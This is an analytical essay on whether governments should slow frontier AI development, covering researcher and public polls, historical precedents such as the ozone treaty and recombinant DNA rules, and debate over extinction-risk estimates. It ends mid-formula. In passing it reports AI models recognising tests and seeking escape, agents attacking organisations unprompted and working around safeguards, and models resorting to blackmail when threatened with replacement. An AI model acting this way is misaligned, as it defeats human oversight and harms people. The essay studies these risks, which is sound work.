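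Irving thinks Amodei is asking for too little. He told Reuters that the companies' version of pacing amounts to "don't speed up a lot", and that people doing something very dangerous should "just slow down". He also said that companies exaggerate how much of the problem is coordination. Amodei wants speed limits, but he wrote in November that a pause is "both infeasible and undesirable". His reasons are that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that the benefits are great, and that he believes developers can build AI safely. He says Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed that.

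By then Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators. Amodei also proposed that legislation include risk assessments, audits and a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement. So he and Irving both fear catastrophe, but they disagree mainly about whether careful developers can make enough progress on safety while they continue development.

### How many researchers want to slow down

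Sandle reported on November 7 that more than half of the AI researchers in a new survey favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. He wrote that unease about the pace of AI was no longer limited to a small group of safety campaigners. If the survey reached a broad sample, it is better evidence of what AI researchers want than a signed statement, however many people sign it, because the survey also counts people who disagree.

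The headline figure for "slowing or stopping" combines people who want slightly slower progress with people who want a halt, so a majority for the two together doesn't imply a majority for either. The category also doesn't specify who would have to slow down, for how long, or whether rivals would do the same.

Polls of the American public show how much the wording could matter. *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026) collects five national polls from 2026. Two from the second half of September asked whether AI companies should stop, slow down, continue at the current pace or speed up.

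| Poll | Stop (%) | Slow down (%) | Keep current pace (%) | Speed up (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBS News/YouGov, September 16–18 | 12 | 43 | 37 | 7 |
| Quinnipiac, September 24–27 | 30 | 47 | 14 | 5 |

The combined share for stopping or slowing was 55% in the CBS poll and 77% in the Quinnipiac poll, a gap too large to be sampling error alone. Quinnipiac asked about "powerful" AI systems and offered the option of stopping or slowing them "until their safety can be evaluated", while CBS mentioned neither power nor safety. The polls took place about a week apart and used different samples, so wording may not explain the whole gap. But many people seem readier to support a halt when it has a stated purpose and end point, and researchers might respond the same way.

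The polls are also relevant to the superintelligence statement's demand for public support. In all five, most respondents thought AI was moving too fast or should slow down, although none of the questions were about superintelligence. The Future of Life Institute asked about it in its own poll, and 64% of respondents said nobody should develop it until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable. Only 5% supported the status quo of unregulated development. Tegmark's claim that 95% of Americans "don't want a race to superintelligence" seems to rest on that 5%, but people who want some regulation, or have no opinion, don't necessarily oppose the race.

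Majority support for a slower pace would not mean agreement on when to speed up again. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* recommends surveying AI experts in the United States and China about the main risks and the best ways to address them. It predicts that the experts would disagree, with no clear majority view, but that their beliefs would converge as the risks become more apparent.

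### How companies and the government responded

On August 18, OpenAI announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning, according to Axios. It then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from September 20 to October 1, after a research model gained limited access to the internet, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). OpenAI made both pauses in response to internal problems. They support Irving's point that a developer can slow down without waiting for its rivals, but pauses of about two weeks are little evidence of whether it could sustain one lasting months. OpenAI and Anthropic both released new models in September, although OpenAI held back a more powerful one.

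President Donald Trump rejected calls for a slowdown, the central aim of Amodei's plan. Hendrix reports that Trump told reporters in September that the United States was ahead of China and that "whoever wins AI, wins", but accepted that the country could have guardrails. According to Amodei, the White House later backed steps similar to the embedded evaluators in his plan and set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents.

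On September 18, six days after Amodei's essay, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. They alleged that the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement among competitors by publicly supporting a slowdown, the Associated Press reported. Amodei had written that some forms of coordination would be "legally challenging" and need government support, and he had asked for a narrow antitrust exemption for talks about safety. Altman said that safety work need not wait for an exemption. Whatever the courts decide, the suit gives executives a reason not to endorse a slowdown together, so their silence after it was filed is weaker evidence that they oppose one.

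## How governments acted before scientists agreed in other fields

People who want governments to slow AI development are asking them to act while researchers still disagree about the danger. Governments have acted that early on other technologies, with mixed results, and on climate change they mostly waited. A few famous cases show that governments can act on incomplete evidence, and what made doing so easier or harder. They can't show how often early action works, because people mainly remember the great successes and failures.

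### The ozone layer

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are stable, non-toxic chemicals that manufacturers once used in refrigerators, spray cans and thousands of other products. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that CFCs drift up into the stratosphere, where radiation breaks them apart and releases chlorine. The chlorine could destroy ozone, the gas that shields living things from ultraviolet light.

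This was still an unproven theory when governments began formal talks on limiting CFCs in December 1986. Richard Benedick, the chief US negotiator, later told the Senate in *The Case of the Montreal Protocol* (2005) that thirty years of measurements had shown no statistically meaningful loss of ozone over the middle latitudes. He added that computer models predicted no global loss for at least another twenty years at existing emissions, and that their predictions changed with every refinement. British scientists had reported in 1985 that springtime ozone over Antarctica was about 40% lower than in the 1960s. But the models hadn't predicted this "hole", and most scientists thought it was an anomaly that might have natural causes.

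The European Community, Japan and the Soviet Union opposed controls on CFCs, arguing that alternatives didn't exist or cost too much. Benedick recalls finding an official European instruction drafted on a chemical company's letterhead. American industry accepted the idea of international controls before the talks began, but some officials in President Ronald Reagan's administration fought them, suggesting that people could wear hats and sunglasses instead. Reagan decided in favour of strong controls and gave handwritten guidance on the negotiations, according to the National Security Archive's *Ronald Reagan Climate Hero* (2024).

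Governments signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987, before scientists had settled the cause of the Antarctic ozone hole. An earlier treaty, the Vienna Convention of 1985, had provided for research and monitoring but no controls, according to IISD's *Healing the Ozone Layer Through Diplomacy*. In March 1988 an international panel reported that CFCs and related chemicals were responsible for the hole, and that ozone had also thinned over much of the northern hemisphere. The models behind the treaty had underestimated the damage. Governments then tightened the controls and eventually extended them from 8 chemicals to more than 90.

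The ozone layer is now recovering. If current policies continue, it should return to its 1980 level by about 2066 over Antarctica, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere, according to the World Meteorological Organization's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*. The 2026 hole was the seventh-largest in 48 years, but the US agency NOAA (2026) attributes its size to unusual weather and reports that it would have been larger without the cuts in ozone-destroying chemicals.

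Governments acted before scientists agreed on the cause of the ozone hole, but they did have a joint assessment of the atmosphere by about 150 scientists from several countries. It set out what the scientists knew and didn't know, much as the *International AI Safety Report* does now. Benedick calls a shared body of data and analysis a "prerequisite" for the treaty. He has an interest in praising a treaty he negotiated, but later measurements support his view.

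### Recombinant DNA

Recombinant DNA combines genes from different species. In the early 1970s the biochemist Paul Berg planned to work with genes from a virus that causes tumours. A colleague, Robert Pollack, worried that the combined DNA might get into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Nobody had evidence that this would hurt anyone, but Berg postponed the work because he couldn't be certain that his staff would be safe.

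Other researchers soon put a gene for antibiotic resistance into *E. coli*, which made the question more pressing. In July 1974 Berg and a small group of scientists published a letter asking for a halt to recombinant DNA research until an international conference could assess the hazards. Many scientists protested, but everyone complied, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*. Seven months later, about 150 scientists met for the conference at Asilomar, California, and decided, though not unanimously, that research should go ahead under strict rules.

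The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US government's medical research agency, issued those rules in July 1976. The rules required stricter precautions for experiments suspected to be more dangerous. Those thought least dangerous needed only ordinary laboratory practice, while those thought most dangerous needed airlocks, protective clothing and showers on the way out. For some experiments, researchers also had to use bacteria so weakened that only about one in 100 million would survive outside the laboratory. Legislators proposed laws to control the research, but none passed.

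Within a few years, experience under the rules showed that the dangers were minimal, as many scientists had expected, and the NIH relaxed the rules. In hindsight, the precautions prevented little harm. The National Library of Medicine says that the halt slowed progress only briefly, and that common rules then helped the work move forward and calmed public fears. But it doesn't estimate how much research the rules delayed or prevented.

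### Climate change

In 1896, the Swedish scientist Svante Arrhenius made the first estimate of how much human carbon dioxide emissions would warm the planet. Cotra estimates that scientists took about eighty more years to reach a consensus, and the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) published its first report in 1990. Doubt doesn't account for all of those 94 years, since hardly anyone was proposing to limit emissions for most of that time.

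Governments founded the IPCC in 1988, partly on the model of the ozone assessments. Until then, a small and largely self-selected group of scientists had assessed climate change. Benedick had recommended a larger body supervised by governments because he thought its findings would be more credible. Some officials who usually opposed environmental rules liked the idea because they expected it to give governments more control over the science, and environmental groups feared it for the same reason. Benedick was confident that most scientists would resist political pressure, and he thinks the IPCC's later work largely justified that confidence.

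Even after the IPCC began reporting, opponents of action continued to cite scientific doubt. According to Benedick, they repeatedly presented the Heidelberg Appeal as proof that most scientists rejected the danger. More than 4,000 people signed it, including over 70 Nobel laureates, but it was a general statement about the importance of science and never mentioned the climate. Its misuse is an extreme example of reading too much into a long list of signatures, which people can also do with the AI statements.

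Benedick also criticises environmental groups for exaggerating the danger after the hot summer of 1988. When the predicted disasters didn't come soon, he says, the American public lost interest. Warnings that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade could have a similar effect if the decade ends without a catastrophe, even if the danger remains.

The scientists who discovered the ozone hole later contrasted the quick response to it with stalled climate talks, according to Discover's *Why the Ozone Hole Prompted Global Action*. Governments adopted the ozone treaty before scientists agreed on the cause of the hole, while climate talks stalled long after scientists broadly agreed on the cause of warming. Scientific consensus is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for strong action. Cost also matters, and fossil fuels were much harder to replace than CFCs.

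### Europe's halt on genetically modified crops

Precaution can also continue for years without good evidence of harm. The European Union stopped approving new genetically modified crops from 1998 to 2004, according to BioWorld. The EU never formally adopted this policy, but five member states, the European Commission or both prevented approvals, according to InforMEA's summary of the later trade case.

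The EU argued that GM crops posed serious health risks that took time to evaluate, according to Just Food's *WTO trade ruling is expected to favour GM foods*. It also said it needed to gather data from companies and update its rules. The United States, Canada and Argentina thought the halt had more to do with protecting European business, according to Our World Is Not For Sale's *Biotech industry hails WTO ruling, greens annoyed*. In 2003 they complained to the World Trade Organization (WTO).

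A WTO panel ruled in 2006 that a general halt on EU approvals of GM crops had existed from June 1999 to August 2003 and had caused undue delay. The EU had "categorically denied" the halt, according to *Measures Affecting the Approval and Marketing of Biotech Products*, from the Office of the US Trade Representative. The panel found undue delays for 24 products, IISD reports. It also found that EU countries that had banned crops the EU had already approved had not provided enough scientific evidence of a risk. The ruling on the general halt concerned procedure, so it did not establish that GM crops were safe. But the finding on national bans makes it hard to defend those bans as a response to evidence.

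US industry groups said the halt had cost American exporters about $300 million a year since 1998, according to CORDIS's *WTO reiterates ruling against EU's defacto GM moratorium*. That would come to about $1.8 billion over six years. Just Food called the direct economic impact "comparatively small". The industry had a reason to choose a high figure, but its estimate leaves out any losses to European farmers and shoppers, and any useful crops that companies decided not to develop.

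The effects also outlasted the policy. Lieberman and Zito report in *Contested frames* that GM foods were still not readily available in the EU four years after the ruling. A Greenpeace adviser had predicted this, saying that European consumers and farmers remained opposed. Public opposition can therefore last long after officials decide to proceed, and it could prolong any ban that needs public support to end, such as the one proposed in the *Statement on Superintelligence*.

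### How often early warnings prove false

The *precautionary principle* is the idea that governments should act to prevent serious harm before scientists have resolved every doubt about its cause. Critics say it leads governments to regulate many dangers that don't exist. *The precautionary principle and false alarms* (Hansen and Tickner, 2013) examines this claim in a report for the European Environment Agency. It builds on *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health* (Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner, 2007).

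Researchers searched the literature and interviewed experts to find cases that had been called false alarms. They found 88 and checked each against later scientific reviews. They counted a case as a false alarm only if regulators had acted against a suspected risk and later evidence gave "high confidence", meaning at least 67%, that the risk didn't exist. Four of the 88 cases met both conditions.

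| Hansen and Tickner's verdict | Cases |
|---|---|
| Real risk | 28 |
| Evidence still uncertain or disputed | 32 |
| Alarm that led to no regulation | 11 |
| Critics considered only part of the risk | 7 |
| Reducing one risk could increase another | 6 |
| False alarm | 4 |

The list included ozone depletion and global warming, which Hansen and Tickner classed as real risks, and GM organisms, which they classed as uncertain. The four false alarms were a US vaccination campaign against swine flu in 1976, warning labels on the sweetener saccharin, American regulators' reluctance to allow irradiated food, and a decision to plant extra maize in 1971 in case a crop disease returned.

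Four in 88 is about 5%, but that doesn't measure how often precaution goes wrong, because the list consists of accusations, most of them from a few critical books and articles. Some of those critics included plainly real hazards, such as lung cancer from passive smoking, which lowers the share of false alarms. The list also omits needless rules that no critic wrote about. For example, recombinant DNA research isn't on it, although the NIH's early restrictions arguably fit the definition.

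The result also depends on how one counts the uncertain cases. Counting only the real risks and the false alarms gives 4 false alarms in 32, or one in eight. If every uncertain case proved to be a false alarm, the share would be 36 in 88, or 41%. The definition also excludes alarms that never led to regulation, such as the discredited claim that the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine causes autism, even though it led fewer British parents to vaccinate their children.

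Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, objects that Hansen and colleagues called many highly uncertain risks "real", for example by sometimes treating regulators' deliberately cautious assumptions as true values. Hansen and Tickner accept that other researchers might classify some cases differently, but are confident that there are few genuine false alarms. They also conclude that false alarms are much rarer than missed warnings, but their review can't support that comparison because they didn't collect missed warnings in the same way. The review does show that critics' lists of false alarms are a poor guide to how often regulators overreact.

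The swine flu case is a warning against relying on expert agreement alone. In January 1976 a new flu strain infected twelve soldiers in New Jersey, one of whom died. It resembled the virus behind the 1918 pandemic. The experts who met President Gerald Ford voted unanimously to vaccinate the whole US population, and about 40 million people received the vaccine. The feared epidemic never came, and officials suspended the campaign after reports of a rare neurological disease among vaccinated people. By mid-December they knew of 107 cases, including six deaths.

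Hansen and Tickner think the decision was defensible given what scientists knew, but many of the scientists felt that Ford had made up his mind before asking them. Their vote therefore falls short of Miller's idea of a consensus that rests on knowledge. One government adviser had suggested making the vaccine and storing it until the signs were clearer, but a few officials considered this and decided that distribution would take too long once people were falling ill. The plan in *Pacing the Frontier* to prepare the tools for an AI slowdown in advance has the same weakness, since it works only if there is enough warning to use them.

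### How far the cases apply to AI

As in the AI debate, negotiators in the ozone talks had to rely on disputed predictions, and a few large companies had a lot to lose. A long period without visible harm was also misleading. Chlorine over Antarctica roughly tripled with no measurable effect on ozone, then passed a threshold nobody had expected and caused the ozone there to collapse. AI could be similar if some dangers appear only above a certain level of capability.

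But CFCs had substitutes. DuPont, the largest producer, had identified a leading one in 1976 and patented a way of making it in 1980, according to Dialogue Earth. Benedick adds that the treaty's targets were at first beyond the best available technology, but that companies found solutions sooner and more cheaply than anyone had predicted because the treaty had made the research profitable. Limits on AI might likewise encourage companies to invest in safety. However, refrigerator buyers don't care which chemical cools their food, whereas no known safer product offers everything companies hope to gain from AGI. More specialised AI might provide some of it. The treaty's negotiators could also name the eight chemicals they wanted to control, while researchers still disagree about what AGI is.

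The main substitutes for ozone-depleting chemicals turned out to be powerful greenhouse gases. Governments later agreed to phase them down too, which the WMO expects will avoid up to 0.5°C of warming by the end of the century.

The recombinant DNA halt worked in a small, mostly academic field. The NIH funded the vast majority of projects and could withdraw its money from anyone who broke the rules. No public agency has that power over frontier AI companies, which rely on private money and compete for customers. Researchers everywhere followed the 1974 letter's call for a halt, but the leading AI companies ignored the 2023 pause letter. Weakened bacteria were also easier to contain than AI models, which have recognised when they were being tested and looked for ways to escape.

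Climate change differs from AI mainly in speed. Its harm builds up over decades, so governments that start late can still prevent some of the damage. A permanent loss of control over AI would leave no such chance, though researchers disagree about how likely that is. Researchers may also have much less time to gather evidence. If OpenAI meets its 2028 target for an automated AI researcher and the danger follows soon after, governments that wait for a consensus as slow as the one on climate will act too late.

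The ozone and recombinant DNA rules both provided for changes as evidence came in, a feature that would be easier to copy. Governments later tightened the ozone rules, and the NIH loosened its rules on recombinant DNA. Europe's halt on GM crops was never official, so there were no agreed conditions for ending it.

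## Whether such uncertain estimates should guide policy

Most estimates of extinction risk from AI that reach policymakers are personal judgments, and they differ enormously. The governments that limited CFCs could at least draw on measurements of the atmosphere. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), Narayanan and Kapoor argued that governments should not base policy on these AI estimates.

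### The argument against using the probabilities

Narayanan and Kapoor object to governments acting on forecasts of AI risk, though not in principle to academics and companies making them, or to giving a one-off event a probability. They object because citizens can fairly ask why they should believe a forecast their government acts on. A forecaster could try to answer with past events, a theory, or personal judgment.

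An insurer estimates a driver's risk of an accident from the records of similar drivers, who form a *reference class*. Choosing the class takes some judgment, but different choices might change the estimate by only 20% or so, which is good enough for selling insurance. Extinction caused by AI has no such class. Forecasters have tried using the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people, but none of these shows whether anyone will build a superintelligence or lose control of it.

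With a tested theory, scientists can estimate the risk of an event that nobody has recorded. Nobody has recorded an asteroid causing a global catastrophe, but scientists have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate to how often large ones occur. With physics and data from nuclear tests, they can also work out how big an impact would have to be to darken the skies and ruin agriculture. The danger from AI depends on how the technology progresses and how people govern it, and nobody has a comparable model of either.

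The remaining basis for such estimates is personal judgment, which Narayanan and Kapoor call guesswork. In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, the middle half of the AI experts' estimates of the chance of human extinction by 2100 ranged from 0.25% to 12%. A quarter of the superforecasters gave 1% or more, while another quarter gave figures too close to zero to see on a graph. Few of their written explanations relied on a quantitative model.

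A good record of forecasting elections is little evidence of skill at forecasting the dangers of AGI, which are a very different subject. It also wouldn't reveal a tendency to exaggerate rare dangers. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine one forecaster who always gives the true probability and another who does the same but never goes below 1%. The second would rate a one-in-a-million danger 10,000 times too high. It would take about a hundred million forecasts to be 95% sure that the first would score higher under one common scoring rule, and about a trillion under another.

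Those totals assume that the two people forecast different events, so that luck affects their scores separately. If they answered the same questions, as people in a tournament do, most of the luck would cancel out and about 100,000 questions would be enough. About 1,000 would be enough if every event had a true probability below 1%. Such exaggeration is therefore easier to detect than Narayanan and Kapoor suggest, but the 2022 tournament's 38 resolved questions are still far too few to detect it.

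The rest of the argument is about legitimacy. Narayanan and Kapoor hold that a liberal state should not restrict people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. They give the example of limits on the open release of AI models, which would harm some companies and users much more than others. In their view, a government that imposed such limits would owe those harmed an explanation but could offer only a forecaster's hunch.

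This principle puts the burden of proof on whoever wants the restriction, but governments don't always put it there. Drug companies, for instance, must show that a medicine is acceptably safe before they sell it. People who never agreed to bear the risks of AI could also reasonably reject a developer's belief that those risks are worth taking. The principle is a strong reason for governments to explain themselves, but it isn't enough on its own to settle who should bear the burden of proof.

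Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that governments should choose policies that would help on balance even if the risk were negligible. They want governments to reject limits on AI development because they think such limits would probably make extinction more likely.

### Treating the risk as negligible is also an estimate

Molly Hickman, then a product manager at the forecasting platform Metaculus, wrote one of the main replies to Narayanan and Kapoor, *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* (Hickman, 2024). She points out that calling a risk "negligible" is also a claim about its probability, only a vaguer one, and asks how much they think limits on development would increase the danger. A reader who commented on Narayanan and Kapoor's essay added that if nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can be confident that such limits are unnecessary. In that case, governments should also check that their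 policies would help if the risk were high.

The objection works well against the advice to reject limits on development, which Narayanan and Kapoor defended in *AI as Normal Technology*, their 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They argue that restricting who can build powerful AI would concentrate it in a few companies, so a single leak or failed safeguard could do more damage. This is plausible, but it is a judgment about an unprecedented situation, and no reference class or tested theory supports it.

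A government can't avoid judging the risk, but that doesn't make 10% a better judgment than 0.1%. The blogger Scott Alexander writes in *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities* that someone with no knowledge of whether AI could destroy the world should say 50%. That answer depends on how one divides the possibilities. Someone just as ignorant who divided them into extinction, permanent disempowerment and neither would give each a third. Alexander's more useful point is that nobody is that ignorant, since everyone knows that most technologies don't destroy the world. But people who start from such facts still reach very different numbers.

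### Expert judgment in defence and public health

Governments already rely on expert judgment about events with few precedents. In December 2021, Metaculus asked forecasters whether Russia would invade Ukrainian territory before 2023. Hickman reports that their combined estimate was 34% on December 15, 45% on January 28 and 70% on February 11. On February 9, Al Jazeera published an article headlined "No, Russia Will Not Invade Ukraine". The invasion began on February 24, 2022.

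She also cites James Acton, who compared forecasting the use of nuclear weapons today to forecasting a modern US election from the results before 1804. Acton still thinks people should try, partly because trying makes them ask which events would raise the risk. Researchers have used reciprocal scoring to forecast the effects of Covid-19 policies, and Narayanan and Kapoor accept that it worked as well as ordinary scoring in that case.

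These examples show that governments can consult experts without waiting for a reference class of similar past events. But the Ukraine question was resolved within eleven weeks, and forecasters could follow events as they happened. Researchers could also check the Covid-19 forecasts against the outcomes. Even in these fields, expert judgment can fail, as it did in the unanimous 1976 vote for swine flu vaccination.

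Nuclear war is the closer comparison. Governments have kept hotlines and safety rules for decades without agreeing on the yearly chance of a nuclear war. That precedent supports preparing for an AI catastrophe based on expert concern, but it gives no reason to treat the experts' percentages as accurate.

### Whether anyone can be sure the risk is negligible

Narayanan and Kapoor treat the wide spread of estimates as a reason to ignore them, but the spread also counts against anyone who is sure that the danger is tiny. *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026) reports that more than half of the 1,580 researchers in the 2024 Expert Survey on Progress in AI saw at least a 10% chance of extinction or similarly severe disempowerment.

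Some sceptics accept that uncertain estimates should influence policy. Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, is broadly sympathetic to doubts about imminent superintelligence, but knows of no decisive argument against it. He thinks the possibility that the worried side is right should "weigh heavily on collective decision making".

The range of estimates, from nearly zero to 12%, can't show how large the risk is. If everyone is guessing, it reflects differences of opinion more than the danger itself. Averaging the guesses doesn't solve the problem. Bates argues in *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk* that means mislead when the uncertainty spans several orders of magnitude, and puts the risk of a catastrophe from out-of-control AGI at about 1.6%. Bates presents this as radically low for the contest the essay was written for, but few governments would ignore a 1.6% chance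 of catastrophe.

Being unable to rule out a danger is also not enough to justify a policy. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of an alien landing, which nobody can strictly rule out but which governments rightly don't spend much time on. AI differs because there is evidence for parts of the feared mechanism. Companies are trying to automate AI research, and in 2026 AI agents attacked outside organisations without anyone telling them to. This evidence makes the danger worth investigating, regardless of the survey results.

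### Cotra's middle position

Ajeya Cotra thinks the danger is serious but largely defends the standards of evidence that make it hard to act on. Cotra compares science with a court, which excludes hearsay even when it makes guilt more likely. Scientists likewise exclude evidence and arguments that a perfectly rational person would use, so science often reaches the truth later than the most far-sighted individuals.

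In return, it produces findings that people can accept whatever they believed beforehand. Rules such as peer review and registering a study's methods in advance offer some protection even when researchers are biased or have conflicts of interest. Cotra suspects that looser rules in courts would give the state more freedom to punish people it finds inconvenient, rather than deliver faster justice. For the same reason, she fears that looser norms in policy would bring vaccine bans.

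A speculative argument lacks strong evidence, but it isn't necessarily wrong. Arrhenius's early estimate of global warming was speculative too. AI is changing much faster than researchers can build a well-grounded picture of it, so proof that meets the usual standard could come too late.

Cotra doesn't expect the evidence to become nearly as solid as the evidence that smoking causes lung cancer, but she still hopes for a consensus strong enough to support serious technical standards. Researchers no longer have to speculate about whether people will build AI agents, connect them to the internet and let them run unsupervised. They can study thousands of public examples of agents lying, cheating and working around safeguards, and see whose predictions come true.

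Her hope is most plausible for narrow findings. Scientists can agree that models behave differently when they recognise a test without agreeing on the chance of extinction, and that finding would already support a rule about how companies test models. A limit on the pace of development would need agreement on much more. The essay doesn't estimate how likely a timely consensus is, which a reader asked about. It also doesn't say what governments should do if the consensus doesn't form in time.

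### The charge of false precision

In September 2026, Evan Hubinger posted that the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade was more than 10%. Several writers then objected to the number itself. *‘P(doom)’ Is Just Vibes Masquerading as Science* (Wright, 2026) and *The problem with P(doom)* (Harford, 2026) treated such figures as little more than inventions. *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes* (Gold, 2026) argued that stating a probability implies expertise. Most people would take Hubinger's figure for an expert estimate, although nobody has observed an extinction caused by AI and no field has a record of predicting one.

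"More than 10%" is imprecise, since it covers everything from 10% to certainty. Gold's complaint is about the number's apparent authority, because a reader may mistake it for the result of a measurement. Numbers can also change as people repeat them. *Stop trusting the extinction math* (Shendruk, 2026), which warns readers about the figure, quotes Hubinger's phrase "within the next decade" but soon afterwards restates it as "by 2030", shortening the period from ten years to about four.

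The physicist Davila Montenegro (2026) examines a similar change in *When an AI Warning Becomes a Deadline for Human Extinction*. Jacob Coxon had written that people building AI believe it "could" kill everyone by the end of the decade. Davila Montenegro worries that people who repeat such a warning will drop the "could" and present the date as established. He sees good reasons to investigate catastrophic risks, but no evidence that justifies telling the public that extinction within four years is established science.

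Predicting a date for human extinction by AI also requires separate arguments that AI will develop dangerous abilities by then, that somebody will deploy it, and that it will defeat the safeguards and kill everyone. Davila Montenegro warns against simply multiplying guessed probabilities for these steps, because the steps may be linked. If three steps each have a 50% chance, the chance of all three is 12.5% if they are independent, but it could be as high as 50% if the same conditions would bring about all of them.

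He makes a related point about laboratory results. In 2025 Anthropic tested 16 models in simulated companies, deliberately limiting their harmless options, and some resorted to blackmail when threatened with replacement. The experiment showed that models can fail this way, but it did not measure how often they would fail in ordinary use, let alone the probability of extinction. Davila Montenegro wants editors to say near the top of an article whether a claim rests on an experiment, a forecast or a hypothetical scenario, and whether any probability comes from a model or from someone's judgment.

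Alexander defends numerical estimates as clearer than words. *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities* argues that "unlikely" could mean 5% or 25%, and that people may want to act differently in the two cases. It also cites research on superforecasters in which an exact figure such as 23% proved more accurate than the same figure rounded to 20%. But that research measured accuracy on questions whose answers later became known, so it doesn't show that the second digit, or even the first, means anything in an estimate of extinction risk.

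Alexander agrees that a probability doesn't show how much evidence lies behind it. Someone might give a 50% chance of heads both for a coin known to be fair and for a coin of unknown bias. He thinks anyone who wants to know the difference can ask. That works in conversation, but a minister reading a headline usually can't ask. Risk scientists have a better practice, according to *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation* (2026). They treat a subjective probability as a statement of the assessor's beliefs, allow it to be a range, and expect the assessor to describe the knowledge behind it and how strong that knowledge is.

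### Measuring a risk and exposing assumptions

When a numerical estimate is used as a measurement, its usefulness depends on its accuracy. It can also help people identify their assumptions, even if it is badly wrong.

Hickman gives an example of the second use. A sceptic puts the chance of extinction from AI at one in a million, and a worried person puts it at 10%. Both would raise their estimates if an AI-enabled cyberattack shut down the US power grid for a day. The sceptic sees a 1% chance of such an attack and would raise the estimate to one in a thousand if it happened. The worried person sees an 80% chance and would move only to 10.2%. By comparing these numbers, the two can identify a disagreement about cyberattacks that they can discuss and eventually settle.

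Stating the estimates as numbers also exposes a mistake. If the attack has a 1% chance of happening and would leave a one-in-a-thousand chance of extinction, the chance of extinction by that route alone is one in 100,000, which is ten times the sceptic's total. The sceptic has to change at least one of the figures. If the sceptic had said only that extinction was "very unlikely", and would be "a bit less unlikely" after an attack, the contradiction would have been easy to miss.

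*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) accepts that a single extinction probability can be informative if the forecaster makes clear the period, the evidence, the definition of the outcome, and the assumptions about how people will use AI. Otherwise, two people may give different numbers because they have different circumstances in mind. The paper suggests asking which assumptions matter most, what evidence would change the estimate, and which measures would work across a range of plausible conditions.

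Listeners can hear a probability estimate and still not learn how large the risk is or why the speaker believes the estimate. Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, for example, described herself as a techno-optimist because her p(doom) was only 15%. Narayanan and Kapoor would reserve the term for people whose estimates were about a thousand times lower.

### Which policies need a probability

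A ban justified by the number of deaths it is expected to prevent is the clearest case of a policy that needs a probability. Its supporters would have to estimate the risk with and without the ban, and what people would lose because of it. A second reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay pointed out that the risk if people did nothing is itself hard to estimate, because companies already try to make AI controllable to satisfy customers who want products that follow instructions. If these estimates are wrong by a factor of a hundred, the conclusion about the ban may be wrong too.

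The same weakness affects smaller decisions when people justify them in this way. In October 2026 the mathematician Timothy Gowers explained in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* why he had joined the advisory panel of a new institute for mathematical research on AI safety. He describes the reasoning that if mathematicians cut the probability of extinction by 0.1%, they would save more than eight million lives in expectation. If they cut it by a thousandth as much, the figure would be about 8,000, and nobody knows which is closer to the truth. But Gowers (2026) also gives a reason that doesn't depend on the calculation. He doesn't know how worried to be, and the stakes are high enough that he wants more people to think about it.

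Research funding, reporting duties and independent testing can be justified even when estimates are uncertain, because they produce the missing information. They also help with undisputed harms, such as fraud and faulty software, so people with opposite expectations about AI can support them. In 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor wrote *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, published in Asterisk, with three of the *AI 2027* forecasters, whose scenario has AI automating AI research and soon becoming superintelligent. They all wanted companies to disclose their safety measures, independent auditors to test models during and after training, and governments to develop in-house expertise. They also agreed on protecting whistleblowers, funding alignment research and keeping current AI from controlling critical systems.

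A government can't study every possible danger, so it still needs a way to choose among them. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) proposes asking how severe a danger would be, how plausible it is and whether workable safeguards exist. To judge plausibility, people assess the quality of the evidence on each side, which they can do without agreeing on a percentage. That judgment can justify starting a research programme, but it is a poor guide to whether the programme should cost ten million dollars or ten billion.

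Some bans, including the one proposed in the *Statement on Superintelligence*, don't rest on estimates of expected deaths either. Supporters of that ban need to show that the danger is plausible and severe, but they don't need to give it a particular probability. They also need to show that developers should bear the burden of proof, and to answer citizens who reasonably disagree.

The hardest choices involve policies that reduce one danger but increase another. Narayanan and Kapoor favour *resilience*, which means preparing society to limit and recover from harm. Much of this preparation, such as early warning systems, would help whatever AI turns out to be like. But they concede in *AI as Normal Technology* that promoting competition and open models could make a superintelligence harder to control. They still recommend promoting both cautiously, while being ready to change course. *The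 missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) keeps resilience central and announces a new organisation that will gather evidence on matters including recursive self-improvement. A government that promotes open models on this advice is assuming, even if it publishes no probability, that an uncontrollable superintelligence is unlikely to arrive soon. It could make that assumption easier to challenge by stating in advance what evidence would change its mind.

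## How disagreement bears on the decision to slow down

A government deciding whether to slow AI development has to compare what would happen with and without a delay. Let p be the probability of a catastrophe without the delay, q the probability with it, L the loss if the catastrophe happens, and D the cost of the delay in the same units as L. If only expected losses matter, slowing down pays when

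(p − q) × L > D

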